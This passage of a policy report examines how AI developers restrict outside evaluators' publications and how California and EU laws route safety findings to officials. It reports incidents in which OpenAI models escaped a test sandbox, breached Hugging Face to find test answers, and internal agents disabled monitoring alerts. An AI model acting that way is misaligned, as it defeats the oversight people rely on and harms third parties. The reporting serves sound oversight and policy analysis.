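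Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement and the correspondence. But Apollo could complain while the pilot was still running, and OpenAI had to answer. Under METR's older confidentiality agreements, or in a pilot that a company could leave silently, outsiders might never have heard about the dispute. A company can also avoid a bad finding more effectively by narrowing the evaluation's scope than by redacting the results, because the evaluator then never makes the finding.

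### The publication terms compared

| Assessment | Control over publication | What the developer can withhold | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of misalignment risks at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto it | Any part of the review | METR reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| METR's assessment of AI research inside Anthropic, published November 2026 | Anthropic has no veto | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
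| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Apollo publishes two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce inside OpenAI, from December 2026 | Transluce has editorial control | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

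The newer agreements are clearly better than a veto. Apollo's agreement also protects findings from redaction if they merely make the developer look bad, as Charnock and colleagues recommend. This rule will be hard to enforce when the same sentence is both sensitive and embarrassing. Apollo's right to describe the effect of a redaction is probably the stronger protection.

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. A short delay makes sense for a safeguard weakness that engineers can fix, as it does for flaws in ordinary software. It makes less sense for a finding about past conduct, because publishing that immediately is no more dangerous than publishing it weeks later.

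The most restrictive term in the table covers internal-only models. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but can publish nothing about the results. Developers' unreleased models are often stronger than their public ones. If Transluce found that the internal model deceived its testers far more often than the released models did, the public report would cover only the released ones. Readers would get too favourable an impression of the company, even if every sentence in the report were true.

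Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can compare the complete text with the public one, so it can recognise a redaction that only protects the company's reputation. It is independent of management, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment. Disputes about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the committee, which Transluce can also approach directly. This closely follows the escalation route that Charnock and colleagues propose, but the agreement with Transluce leaves out their last resort, a government agency.

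### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR tested the Anthropic arrangement by studying how much of Anthropic's work on building better AI systems was done by AI, and published its findings on November 5, 2026. The subject is of great public interest because, if AI systems do much of this work, progress could accelerate beyond the ability of developers or governments to keep it safe.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the project.

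METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It stressed that this estimate was very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. That number grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

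METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. The 1.2 figure is not very reliable, because it combines a rough guess with a rough estimate.

AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary is fair, but it omits that the result covers only well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to measure and probably the ones AI does best.

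### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a redaction statement. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said the missing details were confidential and could help its rivals move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some gaps were hard to describe without revealing the missing information.

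This statement is much more troubling than the one from 2025. In the sabotage review, METR named a single group of redactions that mattered and thought they were justified. Here, a reader trying to choose between the published figures of 1.4 and 1.9 lacks most of the evidence that persuaded METR.

The gap affects forecasts even more than the estimate of the current pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that Anthropic had redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, meaning factors that might stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of computing power. In his summary, METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can use the published numbers to dispute the index, but they have much less evidence with which to dispute the forecasts.

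Full publication might not have produced agreement either. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine them. This ambiguity makes the redactions a greater loss. A competent reader's report would have been a fair substitute for conclusive evidence, but other scientists might have interpreted this evidence differently from METR.

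### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access let it compare Anthropic's public and private wording. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the text METR read in private was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

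METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was consistent with its best estimate of 1.97, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.6. The 1.5% gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3. By reporting only which side of the threshold its estimate fell on, Anthropic left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was about having crossed it. Weapons verdicts that give only "crossed" or "not crossed" have the same fault. Here, though, the missing number would not have helped an attacker, and it is hard to see how a rival could have used it to build a better model.

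METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Cotra read METR's report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that Anthropic had by now crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

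Anthropic deserves some credit for this becoming public. It gave METR the private version of the report, which METR needed to make the comparison. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but it allowed the comparison to be published.

### Secrecy to slow down rivals

Anthropic cited competition as the reason for the November redactions. It did not argue that the redacted evidence would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. In Bostrom's terms, the information was mainly an intellectual property hazard, meaning that its disclosure hurts its owner.

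But Anthropic can argue that the secrecy also serves the public. Amodei has called on companies to slow down. If AI is already advancing too fast for safety, a document that teaches several other developers to move faster could endanger everyone. Someone who accepts Amodei's warning should take this argument seriously. However, the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead, and only people who have read the missing passages can say how much of the secrecy each purpose requires.

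Competitive secrets also go out of date. Rivals may discover a training method within a year or two, whereas a method for making a weapon may stay dangerous for decades. Anthropic could therefore promise to review the redactions after a fixed period and release whatever no longer had competitive value. This would protect its lead in the meantime, and outsiders would know when to ask again.

Cotra (2026) made the opposing case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published in a personal capacity six weeks before METR's report. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Evaluators should therefore behave like scientists, Cotra argues, and gather new evidence and publish as much of it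 as they can, so that readers can rely on their honesty without having to trust their judgement.

Cotra thinks three groups would benefit. Developers would learn how competitors handle a safety problem in enough detail to try the same approach, which is hard to learn privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain far less from moving fast than company employees do, could help set standards. The public could tell which evaluators were competent, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

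The first of these benefits is close to what Anthropic wanted to prevent. The two positions can often be reconciled, because a developer can describe how it monitors its AI agents without explaining how it trains them. This is unusually hard in an assessment of research speed, where the evidence consists largely of details about the company's research, so nearly every informative fact is also commercially sensitive. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property, and the November report shows how extensive those redactions can be.

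Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them in order to have the report. He also urged the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested, so that legislators could read the full report.

Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, requested the unredacted METR report on November 27. Pip White, head of Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company described the redacted information as highly commercially sensitive and said that it could accelerate other developers. White also accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

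Byrne answered the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) wrote that a case against publishing trade secrets doesn't rule out showing them to a parliamentary committee in confidence. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction is sound. Members of Parliament don't train frontier models, so a confidential copy would help a rival only if it leaked. Every additional reader adds to that risk, but Anthropic had already accepted it with METR's staff. White gave a reason in the letter for keeping the evidence from competitors, but did not explain why Members of Parliament couldn't read it confidentially. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

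## Laws that send findings to officials instead of the public

Liam Byrne had to ask Anthropic for METR's unredacted report, and Anthropic refused. California and the European Union require developers to give officials some safety information that the public doesn't see. This suits hazardous findings, because an official can read a dangerous detail without publishing it, but it works only if officials receive the right findings and act on them. California's law had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The state said that OpenAI had not been required to report the break-in.

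### What California makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

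Outsiders can't easily tell which models the law covers, because developers often treat the amount of computing used in training as a trade secret. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and must consider whether anyone other than the developer could check that a model is covered.

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks and how it uses outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping human control.

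Each company sets the thresholds in its own framework, and the state can punish the company for breaking them. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That would make it hard to reword a weapons threshold quietly, as long as the threshold is in the framework.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer might comply by stating whether the model crossed a risk threshold and adding a few lines of explanation. The developer doesn't have to publish an evaluator's own report or say whether the evaluator agreed with its conclusion.

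The developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but not to avoid embarrassment. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53's redaction rule is better than the contracts that let a developer block a METR review for any reason, but nobody checks the redactions before publication. The law also doesn't say who may demand to see the stored unredacted text, so the attorney general would probably need an investigation or a lawsuit to get it. And the duty to explain covers only redactions, so a developer that writes a vague summary doesn't have to explain what it left out.

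### What only the state sees

| Document | When it is due | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days | Everyone |
| Transparency report | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Everyone |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Staff of the state's Office of Emergency Services who need to know |
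| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services and officials who receive it from the office or the attorney general |
| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority |
| Anonymised summary of incidents | Yearly from January 1, 2027 | The legislature and the governor |

Developers send the confidential documents through an online portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Members of the public can also use the portal to report incidents. Cal OES must review incident reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

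Californians normally have a right to request state records. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from that right. The state constitution required the Legislature to justify the exemption, and the Legislature wrote that the documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to black out the dangerous passages, but a weaker reason to exempt the whole document, including the date of an incident and the name of the company.

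The yearly summary will be anonymised and combine incidents, so legislators won't be able to tell from it which company to question, as with the UK AI Security Institute's pooled report. The state can also let companies comply with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own, even if that rule doesn't require reports to California. The office could then stop receiving reports of some incidents it is supposed to summarise.

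Earlier drafts of the bill would have made more information public. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the amended bill, lists changes that lawmakers made to satisfy opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and moved assessments of models that developers use internally from the public documents to the confidential summaries.

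That last change mattered because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased one that OpenAI was testing internally. If OpenAI sent the state a summary of internal risks in the months before the attack, the public can't find out whether the summary mentioned that a model might escape from a test.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the break-in

The public first learned of the attack on July 16, when Hugging Face announced that an automated attacker had breached its systems. Several days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. OpenAI had turned off safety filters to measure how well the models could hack. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting their test environment to the outside, reached the internet and looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped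 Past California's AI Law*.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. One covers death or injury that results from an outsider getting hold of a model's weights, another covers death or injury that results from the developer losing control of the model, and a third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The break-in caused no such harm.

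The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. But it excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reports that this exclusion covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. The wording leaves some doubt, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and hacking a target is different from deceiving OpenAI. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the state would have had to show that the models used deception, rather than just exploiting a software flaw, and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the attack fell below the reporting threshold.

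A later discovery may fit the fourth category better. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If the agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply. OpenAI may have filed a report with the state, but nobody outside government has a right to know whether it did.

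The narrow definition also makes it hard for the public to know how common such events are. As of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that their models escaped containment, and KQED points out that the others' silence doesn't prove they had nothing to disclose. California requires companies to notify people when their personal data is breached, but it doesn't require similar public notice when an AI model escapes from a test.

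In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the state to "expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, defended it in July as a strong law that the governor was willing to sign. By September he was saying that the veto of his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, had been a mistake.

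### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. Contracts can't forbid these disclosures. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

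SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed eligibility, including one that removed contractors. An embedded evaluator, who works for another organisation, therefore seems to have no protection under SB 53, but may see more of a developer's safety problems than most of its staff. SB 53 doesn't protect anyone for taking a problem to a journalist.

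Only the attorney general can enforce the reporting rules. A large developer that fails to publish or report, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Even for the smallest company in this category, $1 million is only 0.2% of yearly revenue. The penalty may deter a company mainly because the attorney general has to file a public lawsuit to collect it.

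### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies another way.

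Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a Model Report explaining its tests, safeguards and reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It gives this report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the EU market. In this copy, the developer may redact only what national-security law requires, so it can't black out trade secrets. The developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith.

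The AI Office gets the full report, but the public may get only a summary or nothing. A developer must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. California guarantees the public a summary for every new frontier model from a large developer but doesn't give officials a fuller version.

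The EU rules give outside evaluators a firmer role. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The Code exempts similarly safe models and developers that search properly but can't find a qualified evaluator. The Model Report must include the evaluators' available reports, as far as their confidentiality agreements with the developer allow. The AI Office can then compare the developer's account with the evaluators'.

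The Code also defines serious incidents more broadly than SB 53. A developer must make an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days of learning that it was involved in a death. A breach can count even if nobody was hurt, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face looks much more likely to qualify under the Code than under SB 53.

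Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. A journalist can still ask for a document under the EU's general access rules. The Commission may refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests, but it must consider whether the public has an overriding interest in disclosure. California's exemption for incident reports does not require officials to weigh the public's interest in disclosure.

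The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers tests on unreleased models. If they are right, the EU's law, like California's, has a gap for these tests, in which developers often find dangerous behaviour.

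### Illinois, New York and Congress

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in other states, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Illinois' SB 315 requires the kind of independent audit that California dropped. Charnock and colleagues report that large developers must hire a third party every year to check that they comply with the law.

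A compliance audit checks only whether a company followed its own framework. If the company promises in it to test for weapons knowledge once a year, and does, the auditor can approve even though the model changed several times between tests. The company also hires its own auditor. How much outsiders can learn depends on how much of the audit the company has to publish. They would learn little more from a certificate than that the company passed, but a list of failures and corrections would let them judge whether the audit had changed anything.

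New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its duties begin on January 1, 2027. Developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish a yearly report. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience handling companies' secrets, though not testing AI models.

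The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill in Congress and has not become law. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that some federal legislation would require audits of frontier companies. A federal audit law would apply to developers that no state law covers, but it could replace stronger state rules, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

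### Who would learn of one hazardous finding

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company whose model gave useful weapons advice in 14 of 40 test sessions, is large enough to fall under SB 53 and has signed the EU's Code. An outside evaluator discovers the weakness after the model's release and reports it to Larkfield on March 3.

| Event | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield releases the model | Everyone can read a summary of its risk assessments | The AI Office gets the full Model Report, and the public may get a summary |
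| March 3: the evaluator reports the weakness | Larkfield doesn't have to tell anyone | Larkfield must update its Model Report if the finding materially undermines its case that the risk is acceptable |
| April 20: a second test shows that the fix mostly worked | Larkfield publishes a new report only if the fixed version counts as "substantially modified" | The AI Office can ask for the results |
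| An attacker uses the advice and kills three people | Probably no report, because the harm is below the law's definition of a catastrophe | Initial report to the AI Office within ten days of Larkfield learning of its model's involvement |
| An attacker uses the advice and kills 100 people | Report to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if more lives are in imminent danger | Initial report within ten days, as above |

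Larkfield could therefore keep the finding from California's officials until the harm was enormous. The quarterly summaries wouldn't reveal it, because they cover only the company's own use of its models. The evaluator could write to the state, but the state's portal is for critical safety incidents, and this finding isn't one. An employee on Larkfield's safety team could tell the attorney general, which might expose the company's false public claim that its safeguards prevented its models from helping with weapons. That false claim could cost Larkfield up to $1 million.

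The EU's rules would probably bring the finding to an official who could demand a fix, though customers might never find out. Larkfield first judges whether the finding undermines its case, but it has some reason to be honest because the Commission could later test the model or ask for the evaluator's report.

Both sets of rules require the developer to report. If Larkfield stays silent and its contract binds the evaluator to secrecy, officials may not know there is anything to ask about. Requiring evaluators to report severe findings directly to a government body would close this gap, but it could also lead developers to choose less thorough evaluators or refuse voluntary tests. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators go to the government only as a last resort. This gives the developer a chance to fix the problem first and seems a reasonable compromise for most findings.

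### California's suit against OpenAI

A court can force disclosure even when a reporting law doesn't apply. After the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, and on November 16 he sued OpenAI. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about safety and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Both remedies go well beyond SB 53's $1 million penalties. According to Boone, the complaint also says that the extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

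If the case goes forward, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. OpenAI might have to hand over internal logs, messages and test results that no evaluator was allowed to publish. The unredacted documents that SB 53 requires it to keep would be an obvious first request.

But the public won't necessarily see this evidence. Judges can seal documents and limit who reads them, and they often do so for trade secrets. This is useful for hazardous findings because a judge with no commercial interest decides what to withhold after hearing from both sides. But a case can take years, and it could settle before much evidence comes out in open court.

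OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It said it had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint is fair in one respect, because some of the evidence Bonta cites, including the agents that could disable monitoring, comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer.

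### Whether officials will act

A serious argument for confidential reporting, which bank supervisors also make, is that companies may describe their failures more frankly if the reports stay private. A law that requires reports can't easily make them candid. SB 53 requires only "a short and plain statement" of an incident, so a company that fears publicity can disclose very little.

Even a frank report is of little use to an official who can't judge it. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, which trusts companies to manage risks and lets government bodies check their claims. But SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services power to test a model or inspect a developer's premises, and lawmakers removed the independent audits that might have checked those claims. The Carnegie report says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the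 government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The state has begun to acquire expertise, but AI companies also want to hire the people who know enough to regulate them. Michael Chen, one of the Carnegie report's authors, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Another author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic, and the adviser Dean Ball has joined OpenAI.

Expert officials would also need more than summaries. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit to see what an auditor gains from more access to a model's internal workings, more test questions, or more computing power. Extra questions and computing power helped more than internal access in measuring bias in small models, but internal access was decisive in catching a developer who substituted a false answer for the model's real one. The simulations were simple, and the substitution test used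 small classifiers, so the exact results may not carry over to frontier models. They suggest that without seeing a company's secrets, officials could check some claims but would struggle to catch a company trying to fool them.

The US federal body best placed to do this work is the government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which earlier assessed DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its director was hired and fired within days in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and by November it had only an acting head. It has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

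The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that in October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders can't check while the centre publishes nothing.

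This also weakens one of the better ideas for handling weapons findings, which is to have a government institute read the hazardous details and vouch for the verdict. The public has reason to accept that assurance only if the institute would say so when it disagreed. An institute that has stopped publishing, and whose staff answer to politicians who want the industry to succeed, can't offer much assurance.

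The White House has also kept some of its own rules from the public. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that in September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged it to release its voluntary AI security framework. President Trump asked leading companies that month for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but ABC News reported in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. There may be good reasons to hide a particular security measure, but there is much less reason to hide what companies have promised, because without that text outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken its promise.

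Officials could keep companies' reports confidential and still tell the public how they handle them. California's office could publish how many reports it received each year, how many it investigated and how long it took to respond. Those numbers wouldn't help an attacker or a rival. SB 53 requires a yearly summary of the incidents but doesn't require the office to say what it did about them.
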